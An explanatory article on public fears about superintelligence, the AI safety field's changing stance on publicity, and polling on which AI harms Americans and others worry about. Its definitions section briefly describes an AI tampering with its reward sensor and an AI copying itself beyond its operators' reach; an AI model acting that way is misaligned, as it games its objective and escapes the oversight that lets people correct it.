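# Public fears about superintelligence, and whether lay concerns belong in AI safety discussions

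## Superintelligence, the AI safety field and its changing view of publicity

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea famous in a 2014 book, and several of the largest AI companies now name superintelligence as their goal, though nobody has built it. A small field of researchers has spent about two decades studying how such a system might go wrong, but for most of that time it paid little attention to public opinion. Most people who are not AI specialists now tell pollsters that advanced AI worries them. They worry more about job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance than about the scenarios the researchers study, and people in and around the field disagree about whether it should take up these concerns.

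### The basic terms

A system would be superintelligent if it could do better research than every chemist, argue better than every lawyer and plan better than every general. Beating every human at chess would not be enough. Four more terms describe what might go wrong.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) gave the example of a system that learns by collecting rewards, as a game-playing program collects points, and discovers that it can tamper with its reward sensor so that it always reports the maximum. Misuse means that people harm others with an AI system that works as intended. For example, a government might run accurate face-recognition software on every street camera to find its critics.

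Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for instance because it has copied itself onto computers its operators cannot reach. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. A dictatorship that AI made impossible to overthrow would count as such damage, even if nobody died when it was established.

The terms overlap. Safety researchers usually imagine loss of control as a result of misalignment, but a careless operator could also cause it, and misuse on a large enough scale could itself be an existential risk.

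### Who is in the field, and who is a lay person

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, organisations and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, especially from systems that escape human control. It includes nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), safety teams inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which Karnofsky helped to run. Much of its early money and talent came from effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 article in Transformer, the two are now hard to tell apart from outside.

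Karnofsky's 2016 essay gives a fair idea of how the field ranks its worries. It ranks misuse and accidents with very powerful AI highest. Unemployment ranks lower because Karnofsky expected it to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. The essay lists better surveillance technology among the developments that could matter a good deal without being "transformative", Karnofsky's term for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution.

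A lay person here means anyone who does not research or build AI, including nurses and truck drivers as well as senators, judges and climate scientists. A lay concern is a worry about AI held by a lay person, whether or not specialists share it. Scholars of AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination by automated systems, count as specialists, though many in AI safety have been quick to dismiss their concerns.

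### Four ways of including the public

People who say the field should include the public can mean different things. They may see the public as an audience to inform, as when a scientist explains loss of control on television, or as a source of research topics, as when a scientist starts a project on surveillance because people keep raising it at town meetings. They may also see the public as political allies, as when a campaigner asks voters to phone their senators, or as decision-makers, who could settle by referendum whether companies may build superintelligence.

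An organisation can favour one of these and reject another, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, has done. Its communications strategy, published on 29 May 2024, named the general public as one of its audiences, reasoning that elected officials want to please their constituents (MIRI, 2024). It also asked readers to vote with existential risk in mind, which treats them as allies. But MIRI had already fixed its goal, a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development, and had no plan to ask the public which risks deserved attention. It also declined to invest in protests or grass-roots organising, explaining that these were not among its strengths and that others were making progress there.

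Evidence that campaigns help to pass laws is a reason to seek allies, but the claim that the public should choose research topics needs a separate argument.

### Early reasons for keeping quiet

For years the field's default was to leave all four alone. Zach Freitas-Groff recorded the reasoning in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* in 2017, a week after asking online whether efforts to make AI safe should include public outreach. The predominant view was that only research was useful at that stage, and that even outreach to elites should wait.

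Four arguments against campaigning had made an impression. The first was that nobody knew how to make an advanced AI system safe, so a campaign would have no specific policy to demand. The second was that regulation might restrict ethical developers and leave the technology to unethical ones, much as industries move to countries with fewer rules. The third was that almost all of the problems lay in the future, and working on AI safety in 2017 was like working on climate change in 1900. The fourth was that governments could in principle ban lethal autonomous weapons, which already existed, but it was not clear how harmful those weapons were.

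Freitas-Groff was only partly persuaded, and thought that coordination among the main developers and rules for autonomous weapons both seemed achievable. Freitas-Groff also doubted that winning over the public would backfire, because careful and friendly outreach need not polarise people the way confrontational outreach might.

Much of the case for avoiding publicity depended on timing. Silence does little harm if superintelligence is many decades away and nobody has a policy to propose, but both conditions became less true as AI improved. The argument that publicity could lead to restrictions on careful developers doesn't depend on timing, and people still make it.

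Funders had their own reason for caution. Karnofsky, whose organisation was about to make AI risk a major priority, thought it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. In Karnofsky's view, drawing attention to the risks had already contributed somewhat to crude or inaccurate media coverage, which could lead to premature or counterproductive regulation.

### The race, and Bostrom's part in it

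A more specific fear was that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. A warning that superintelligence could overpower humanity also implies that it would be the most powerful thing a person could own. Some listeners will conclude that it should be prevented, but others will decide that somebody is bound to build it and that it had better be them. Once two rival groups believe this, each has a reason to hurry, which leaves less time for precautions.

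In the early 2010s, the main aim of people working on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals intended for them) was to avoid this, according to Scott Alexander (2023) in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. As Alexander recalls, the idea was to let DeepMind, a London company and the first big AI developer, go slowly and get everything right, and to avoid hype.

In *Superintelligence*, published in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September, Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system would be hard to control and might take over the world to achieve its goals. The book was dense but became a best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). In January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter asking for research on how to avoid the pitfalls of AI. The request was still modest,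 and the letter's most likely readers were other researchers.

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, was among Bostrom's readers. Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, called the book the best thing he had seen on the topic and described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and believed the answer was "almost definitely not" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to do it first. A commenter on the archive adds that Musk had also read Bostrom's book, and that both men met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

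They launched OpenAI in December 2015, and believed they were taking the danger into account. In a plan from that November, which OpenAI has since published, Altman proposed requiring the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The founders also argued that many AI systems would contain the occasional bad actor better than a single all-powerful system could. In the terms above, this mostly addressed misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* replied that the founders were focused on the wrong problem, because a first superintelligence under anyone's control, even a villain's, would already be better than humanity could reasonably expect.

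Many in the field came to see the launch of OpenAI as a disaster. Scott Alexander wrote that Musk had "murdered" the plan to avoid a race, and Yudkowsky that the launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". Alexander Berger, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, said in an interview that well-meaning efforts to draw attention to the risk might have helped to create DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up the technology as a whole. He added that effective altruists had not grappled much with that possibility.

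There is good evidence that alarm about superintelligence helped create OpenAI, since Altman himself has connected the two. The case against publicity is weaker. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Altman has also credited Yudkowsky as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky also helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, which did not require a best-selling book. The people who joined the race were technologists and investors with money and connections, who could have heard the argument in private conversation. The general public could not have founded a laboratory. OpenAI's founding in 2015 is therefore a better argument against exciting ambitious builders than against informing voters.

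It is also hard to say what would have happened otherwise. Google was already developing the technology, and Altman may have been right that nobody could stop it. On LessWrong, a web forum where much of the field's discussion takes place, one participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* was sceptical about OpenAI's net effect on cooperation for roughly this reason. Publicity probably helped to start the race, but nobody has shown by how much.

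### From near-taboo to open letters

The reluctance lasted through 2022 and extended to the idea of slowing AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) listed the reasons she had heard for dismissing it. A slowdown would mostly affect the United States, and the most careful companies there, so reckless developers would reach advanced AI first. Coordinating the whole world seemed hopeless. Agitating for a slowdown would antagonise friends at the AI companies, whose goodwill the field wanted to keep. And since it was practically impossible to persuade AI professors of the danger, there seemed little chance of persuading any real fraction of humanity.

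Grace thought many of these reasons were at least somewhat wrong, and pointed out that societies routinely hold back valuable technologies, including human cloning and geoengineering. She also suspected some less respectable motives, such as discomfort with opposing other people's projects and the hope of living to see the benefits. She said this was a view from one corner of a large community, but her description of something close to a taboo fits what others remember.

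Her essay appeared on 22 December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within months AI was a common topic of conversation, and the field could no longer limit public attention to it by staying quiet.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted time to develop shared safety rules. They also argued that unelected technology leaders should not decide whether to build minds that might one day replace humans. A week later Yudkowsky argued in TIME that six months was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by international agreement.

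CAIS followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. CAIS said it kept the statement short because experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would open up discussion and show how many of them shared the concern. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The statement proposed no policy, so it was much easier for these executives to sign than the pause letter, which would have stopped their companies' main work for half a year.

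### What 17 insiders thought had gone wrong

*Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR AI published in 2024, draws on 17 semi-structured interviews with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what to do about it, and whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes.

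Nine of the 17 thought the field relied too much on abstract theoretical argument, and eight thought it was too insular. Six said it could communicate better with the wider world. Five said the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing. Three said the field had underestimated public outreach and policy. Of those three, Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments and too little faith in people's ability to coordinate, while Holly Elmore suspected that safety researchers wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work.

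Advocates of a broader movement like to cite the complaint that the field is insular, which eight respondents from inside the field made. Most of them were concerned about its relations with other specialists. Two wanted better relations with AI ethics, two wanted more contact with universities, and two thought that computer scientists undervalued other disciplines. The remaining two came closest to a concern about lay people. They disliked the field's jargon, which puts off newcomers and sounds cultish to some people. These complaints don't show that all eight respondents wanted the public to set the agenda.

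The respondents also disagreed about what better communication would be. Four thought some advocates pushed views that were too extreme or weird, with Yudkowsky and the protest group PauseAI as examples. David Krueger thought the field was too timid and that talking plainly about AI taking over was a good way to get attention. Three said campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported it.

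The sample was small, and the interviewer did not claim it was representative. Everyone in it already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. The counts are minimums, since an expert who did not mention insularity may still have believed in it. The largest gap is that nobody from MIRI was available, although several respondents criticised it and it was then reversing its own policy.

### MIRI turns to the public

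MIRI had changed course before. It began in 2000 aiming to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the alignment problem. It then spent most of its effort on research and on reaching people who might do relevant technical work. By the end of 2020, its leaders judged that their latest research programme had largely failed.

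In early 2024, MIRI announced that it would address policymakers and the public, a shift that dated from 2023. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), explained the reasons in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and policymakers were also more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI had thought possible. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a US Senate forum by asking those present for their probability of doom.

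Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the new plan and said so in a note to the same announcement. This colleague thought that MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that technical arguments aimed at government scientists and company leaders would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

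The reversal is still striking. The old case for silence assumed that ordinary people would misunderstand the argument or ignore it. MIRI changed its mind after trying the argument on them, which is some evidence against that assumption. But MIRI is an interested party, and an article's wide readership is a poor measure of how many readers it persuaded.

### A book, a statement and a protest

As part of MIRI's communications strategy, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a short book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on 16 September 2025. By early October it was on the New York Times best-seller list. They argue that if companies build superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will escape human control and kill everyone. Yudkowsky expected to put some readers off. "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening,"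 he told Semafor for its article *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. He and Soares set out to alarm as many people as they could, unlike Bostrom, whose 2014 book was a philosopher's work that happened to sell.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They listed both lay and specialist concerns, ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to extinction. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump. The condition about public support went further than anything in the 2023 letters because it would give the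 public the power to refuse. The signatories did not specify how to measure that support or who would decide whether it was sufficient.

In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares received Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. On a Saturday in March, demonstrators gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race. Michaël Trazzi, who makes online videos about AI safety, organised the event. The demonstrators made the cautious demand that the heads of AI companies commit to pausing development if everyone else did. That condition addresses the old fear that pausing would hand the lead to somebody worse. Holly Elmore, one of the 17 experts, who had by then founded PauseAI's American branch, gave a speech.

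Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Most were white men, and some carried signs that few passers-by could have understood. Soares, MIRI's president, also spoke there. Two years earlier, in 2024, MIRI had said that it would not invest in protests, though some of its staff joined them as individuals.

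## What people say they fear from AI

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked a national sample of adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

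Quinnipiac also asked people to choose which of two dangers worried them more. More people chose humans using AI to do harm (52%) than autonomous AI agents (33%), which are programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. The poll followed a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised the 33%.

Other pollsters got similar results that autumn. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September. They are also optimistic about scientific advances, and want to slow AI development but not stop it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

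About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. These answers are weaker evidence of fear than they seem, because people can think a safeguard is very important without expecting the harm it is meant to prevent.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. He also brought up *Terminator*, in which robots come back to kill everybody. Many people have both worries, and polls differ mostly in which one they elicit.

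### Why the sample matters

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys about AI for the website Our World in Data. The percentages varied with the wording of the questions, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults offered no middle option, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. In Ipsos's October survey of 2,545 adults, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

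Roser included only probability samples, in which the pollster selects respondents at random. Quinnipiac dialled randomly generated phone numbers. The other four pollsters used online panels whose members they had recruited at random, mostly by writing to random addresses. Nobody can volunteer for such a sample, so enthusiasts and people with a grievance cannot skew it by signing up.

Anyone can join an opt-in panel. Pollsters then weight the answers, counting members of under-represented groups more heavily, such as retired men if the panel has too few of them. Weighting doesn't help if the retired men who join online panels differ from those who don't, or if some members click at random to get through the survey. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

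Careless answers distort small percentages most. If one respondent in ten picks yes or no at random, a belief that nobody holds will show up at 5%, while a belief that half the public holds will stay at 50%. Several well-known AI surveys use opt-in panels, including the CBS/YouGov poll. Large gaps between fears in these surveys deserve more trust than single-digit results.

A poll of a publication's own readers is even weaker evidence of what the public fears. In California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence*, 95% of respondents agreed that AI systems can be used to distort information on purpose, and 90% agreed that profit-driven AI companies cannot be relied on to put truth and safety first. Readers chose whether to take part, and people tend to agree with the statements in a questionnaire, so a result of 90% or more on a question like this mostly reflects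 how the poll was designed.

### Why the wording matters

How worried people seem about AI depends partly on how pollsters ask. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI (Texas Scorecard, *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction*, 2026). Eight days after that poll ended, YouGov (2026) began asking 1,099 adult citizens how they felt about advances in AI and let them tick as many words as they liked. Only 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious" and 38% "skeptical". The samples also differed, but the format probably explains most of the gap, because Quinnipiac's respondents had to say how concerned they were, while YouGov's could skip "concerned" and choose a milder word.

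The way a poll describes AI can also affect the answers. In early 2023 the pollsters at Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later the research organisation Rethink Priorities left out that description and offered a wider range of answers, and 48% expected more good than harm. Its researchers suspected that the description had made people imagine something hostile, but they weren't certain that this caused the difference.

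In another example, from Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), interviewers asked about AI in war in general terms and heard mostly opposition. They also described a success in the military's own terms, telling the same people that the US military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, at a pace impossible without it. In response to that description, more people expressed support than any other view.

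### Which harms worry people most

The AI developer Anthropic (2026) ran the largest survey of specific fears. Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel on Anthropic's behalf. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried".

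Job loss was the top fear at 64%, followed by cognitive dependency (relying on AI until people can no longer think for themselves) at 56% and misinformation at 52%. Surveillance and criminal use, the item closest to fraud, were also among the most common fears. People were less likely to worry about AI "going rogue" than about crime, surveillance or terrorism.

Anthropic gave no percentage for "going rogue", but only three of the 20 harms worried a majority, and none worried fewer than a quarter. The share who feared a rogue AI must therefore lie between a quarter and a half, well below Quinnipiac's 73% for a threat to human survival. News between the two surveys may explain some of the difference. The questions also differed, since Quinnipiac asked about one danger by itself, while Anthropic's respondents saw 19 other harms and had to say whether each one concerned them personally.

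Anthropic sells AI and lobbies on how governments should regulate it, so its role in the survey deserves some suspicion. It wrote the list of harms and decided who counted as worried. But it also published results that reflect badly on its industry. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest share for any institution the survey asked about. A bigger problem is that the sample came from an online panel. The margin of error of 0.6 percentage points covers chance variation, but not any differences between panel members and everyone else.

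Fear of depending on AI seems to be mostly about the future. Only about a fifth of the people who worried about it said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry.

Privacy and children's safety rank higher when people are asked what AI will do to the country. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a probability sample of 1,320 adults in June and July what effect AI would have over the next ten years. Of those surveyed, 69% expected a negative effect on personal privacy and data security, and 6% expected a positive one. For children's safety online, 61% expected a negative effect, and for employment, 58% did. These were the three worst results among 13 areas. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%).

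Fraud ranks higher on other lists. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study in which the website Clearer Thinking recruited 403 Americans online and had them rate 16 concerns one at a time. Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, authoritarian control third, and job losses fourth. The concern that AI systems might suffer came last by a wide margin. The average respondent was at least "somewhat concerned" about superintelligence.

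Jobs ranked first on Anthropic's list and fourth on Clearer Thinking's, while dependency ranked second on one list and did not appear on the other. The order depends a good deal on what the researchers decide to include. On both lists, harms people have already seen, such as layoffs, faked videos and scam calls, rank above those they have only heard about.

Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults in March and April 2026 how they felt about AI, "broadly speaking", and recorded their spoken answers rather than having them choose from a list. The most common worries were that AI would take jobs, that too few rules govern it, and that faked videos and false stories would make it hard to know what is true. Only a few people raised loss of control unprompted, saying that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control of it.

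People also tend to fear more for society than for themselves. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% were more concerned about AI's effect on society than on their own lives, while 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. Fears about jobs follow the same pattern. In a March poll, 70% of Americans said AI would probably reduce the number of job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, a Gallup report from September, found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026).

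### How 73% can fear something that comes last

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans chose which messages on six AI themes would be most likely to make them act, and existential risk came last. What would make people act is not quite the same as what they fear, but the result still looks hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's 73%.

A person can rank human extinction last among several AI harms and still tell a pollster they are concerned about it. Suppose a schoolteacher rates her concern about six harms from 0 to 10, giving job losses 10, children's safety 9, weapons 8, inequality 7, mental health 6 and human extinction 5. If people tell pollsters they are at least "somewhat concerned" about any harm they rate 4 or higher, she will say this about extinction too.

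Suppose a respondent is worried about six harms from AI, and about extinction least. A pollster who asks her only about extinction will count her as concerned. This is called prompted concern, because the pollster raises the subject, and she can say yes without choosing extinction over her other worries. If another pollster asks her to rank all six harms, she will put extinction last, though her opinion hasn't changed. This forced ranking measures only how her worries compare with each other. If every respondent shared her views, 100% would say they were concerned about extinction in the first poll, and 100% would rank it last in the second.

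A third pollster asks her to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. She says the cost of living. This question measures unprompted salience, meaning whether people mention extinction from AI on their own when they could name rent, war, immigration or another AI harm instead.

The wording of Quinnipiac's question makes it even easier to agree. People can accept that something "could potentially" happen even if they think it unlikely, and "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed this out in 2023, after a YouGov poll found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. People might mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be very concerned, just as a parent would be about a 2% chance of losing a child.

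In an online poll of 2,444 adults that April, Rethink Priorities asked separately how likely people thought extinction was and how much they worried about AI from day to day. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In daily life, 72% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, the lowest of the five named causes. The poll is over three years old and AI has changed enormously since, so the differences between the answers are more useful than the levels, which are probably out of date.

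*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a newer poll of 3,008 registered voters, which the magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and did not name AI as a top-two issue.

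By subtraction, only about 2% of voters, or some 60 people in the sample, both thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues. About 4% put AI there without thinking extinction likely, so most of the voters who ranked AI that high seem to have had some other reason. These proportions are rough because the figures are rounded and the groups are small. The "don't care" in the title is also too strong, since a voter can care a good deal about AI and still care more about food prices.

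The 73% is best read as the share of Americans who accept extinction as a reasonable worry once someone raises it, and it is a poor guide to how many would change their vote over the issue.

### How high AI ranks among other problems

Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, "the most important problem facing this country today." In the seven monthly surveys shown in *Most Important Problem*, the category "advancement of computers/technology" never got above 1%, while the government and poor leadership got between 25% and 30%. This probably understates how much AI matters to respondents a little, because someone who answers "unemployment" after a chatbot replaced their coworkers is not counted under technology.

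People are more likely to choose AI as a concern when pollsters include it in a list, but it still ranks below many other issues. It came 29th of 39 issues in a poll described in Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*, though it had risen in importance more than any other. The day before the midterm elections of November 2026, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which respondents ranked the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. People who rank AI low among national issues may still oppose AI projects near them. In another poll mentioned in the same article, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

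Some evidence points the other way. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, GZERO Media (2026) reported in June. That put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. Gallup asks about today's problems instead, and many people may see AI as a future one. If so, its low salience could change quickly.

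### Who worries more

Women worry more than men about AI in most surveys, but it is unclear by how much. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, announced that women were 2.2 times more concerned than men in its report *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), but gave no percentages behind this ratio. Clearer Thinking found a small difference of about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, women were more likely than men to support a pause in AI research, even though they were less likely to believe that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Their support evidently did not depend on expecting superintelligence.

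Younger adults are now more pessimistic about AI than older ones on several measures. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. This weakens the idea that people fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it, since younger adults use it more.

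The evidence conflicts on whether younger people are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Annenberg found that people under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 69% expecting a negative effect on employment. But CBS News (2026), which surveyed 2,064 adults in May, found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs. Unlike Annenberg, CBS used an opt-in panel, which is a reason to prefer Annenberg's result.

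Concern about AI seems to fall with income but rise with education. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects in the Seismic Foundation's survey, and suggest that they see AI as part of a system that already works against them. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than those who had not gone beyond high school. Both findings could be right, since educated workers are the ones whose tasks AI can already do, while poorer people may expect less from any new technology.

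People who use AI a lot tend to worry less about some things, but not about everything. Anthropic found that 54% of people who used AI daily at work feared job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI. In the Annenberg survey, however, nearly equal shares of heavy users, light users and non-users were pessimistic about privacy (69%, 69% and 68%). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users described themselves as worried, compared with half of all Americans.

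The gap between the parties depends on the question:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about job loss from AI | 67% | 62% | Anthropic |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% | Pew, in Roser |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | AP-NORC, in Fortune |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

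Republicans worry about losing jobs to AI almost as much as Democrats do. The parties differ more over speed and regulation, and they may also differ over human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about it, a gap that has opened since 2023.

All these differences are modest compared with the differences between individuals. Clearer Thinking tried to predict each person's overall level of concern from a dozen traits, including age, sex, education, income and politics, but these explained only 8% of the variation. With a sample of 403, the study could have missed small effects but probably not a large one.

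### Outside the United States

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Across the five countries, 60% were concerned that AI would replace human relationships and 57% that it would cause mass unemployment. Among parents, 52% said they would be worried if their child formed a friendship with an AI. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

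AI itself still came low on the list of problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, describe these respondents as "unprompted", but they were rating a list that included AI. If anything, that strengthens the result, since AI ranked low even when people were prompted to consider it.

Between January and April 2025, the Pew Research Center interviewed nationally representative samples totalling 28,333 adults outside the United States, for a comparison of 25 countries in all. In no country was the largest group more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to a passage that Futurism quotes. About half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, so in some countries many people were giving an opinion on something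 they had barely come across.

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. In YouGov's nine-country comparison, *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, Americans, Australians, Britons and Canadians were consistently more negative than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Majorities in most of the nine countries still expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of the research, reports that people in China and India are often more optimistic than Americans and Britons.

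People in the Seismic survey expected AI to do more good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention than in any other area, as *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. Many AI safety researchers, by contrast, fear that AI could help someone engineer a pandemic. A commenter on the post suggested that most respondents were probably thinking of help with the next Covid-19, not of a virus that someone had designed.

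## Surveillance and loss of control: two different worries

People who fear AI surveillance worry that a system will do what its owner wants, while people who fear loss of control worry that it won't. The AI safety field has put most of its effort into loss of control, but the public seems to worry more about surveillance. More of the Americans in Anthropic's survey feared surveillance than AI "going rogue", and Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents.

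Anthropic's survey took place before its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance became public, so news coverage of the dispute can't explain the result. But Anthropic, which wrote the survey's list of harms, was already arguing with the Pentagon in private.

### How cheap watching becomes power

Governments have always been able to collect more information about their citizens than they had the staff to read, and a file is useless until someone reads it. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, points out in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that one percent of East Germany's population served as informants, on top of the full-time officers of the Stasi, the secret police.

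A government might want someone to spend an hour a week reviewing the messages, purchases and movements of each of its 50 million citizens. It would need 1.25 million reviewers working 40 hours a week, plus people to check that the reviewers were loyal. Few governments could afford this, so most people in most countries have gone unwatched most of the time.

AI removes the labour cost of surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how this could happen in the United States in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little alone, but a capable AI system could combine them into a comprehensive picture of each person's life, for everyone at once. Removing names from the data may not help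 much. Research by Lermen and colleagues, which Barak cites, found that language models can identify the people behind anonymous records on a large scale.

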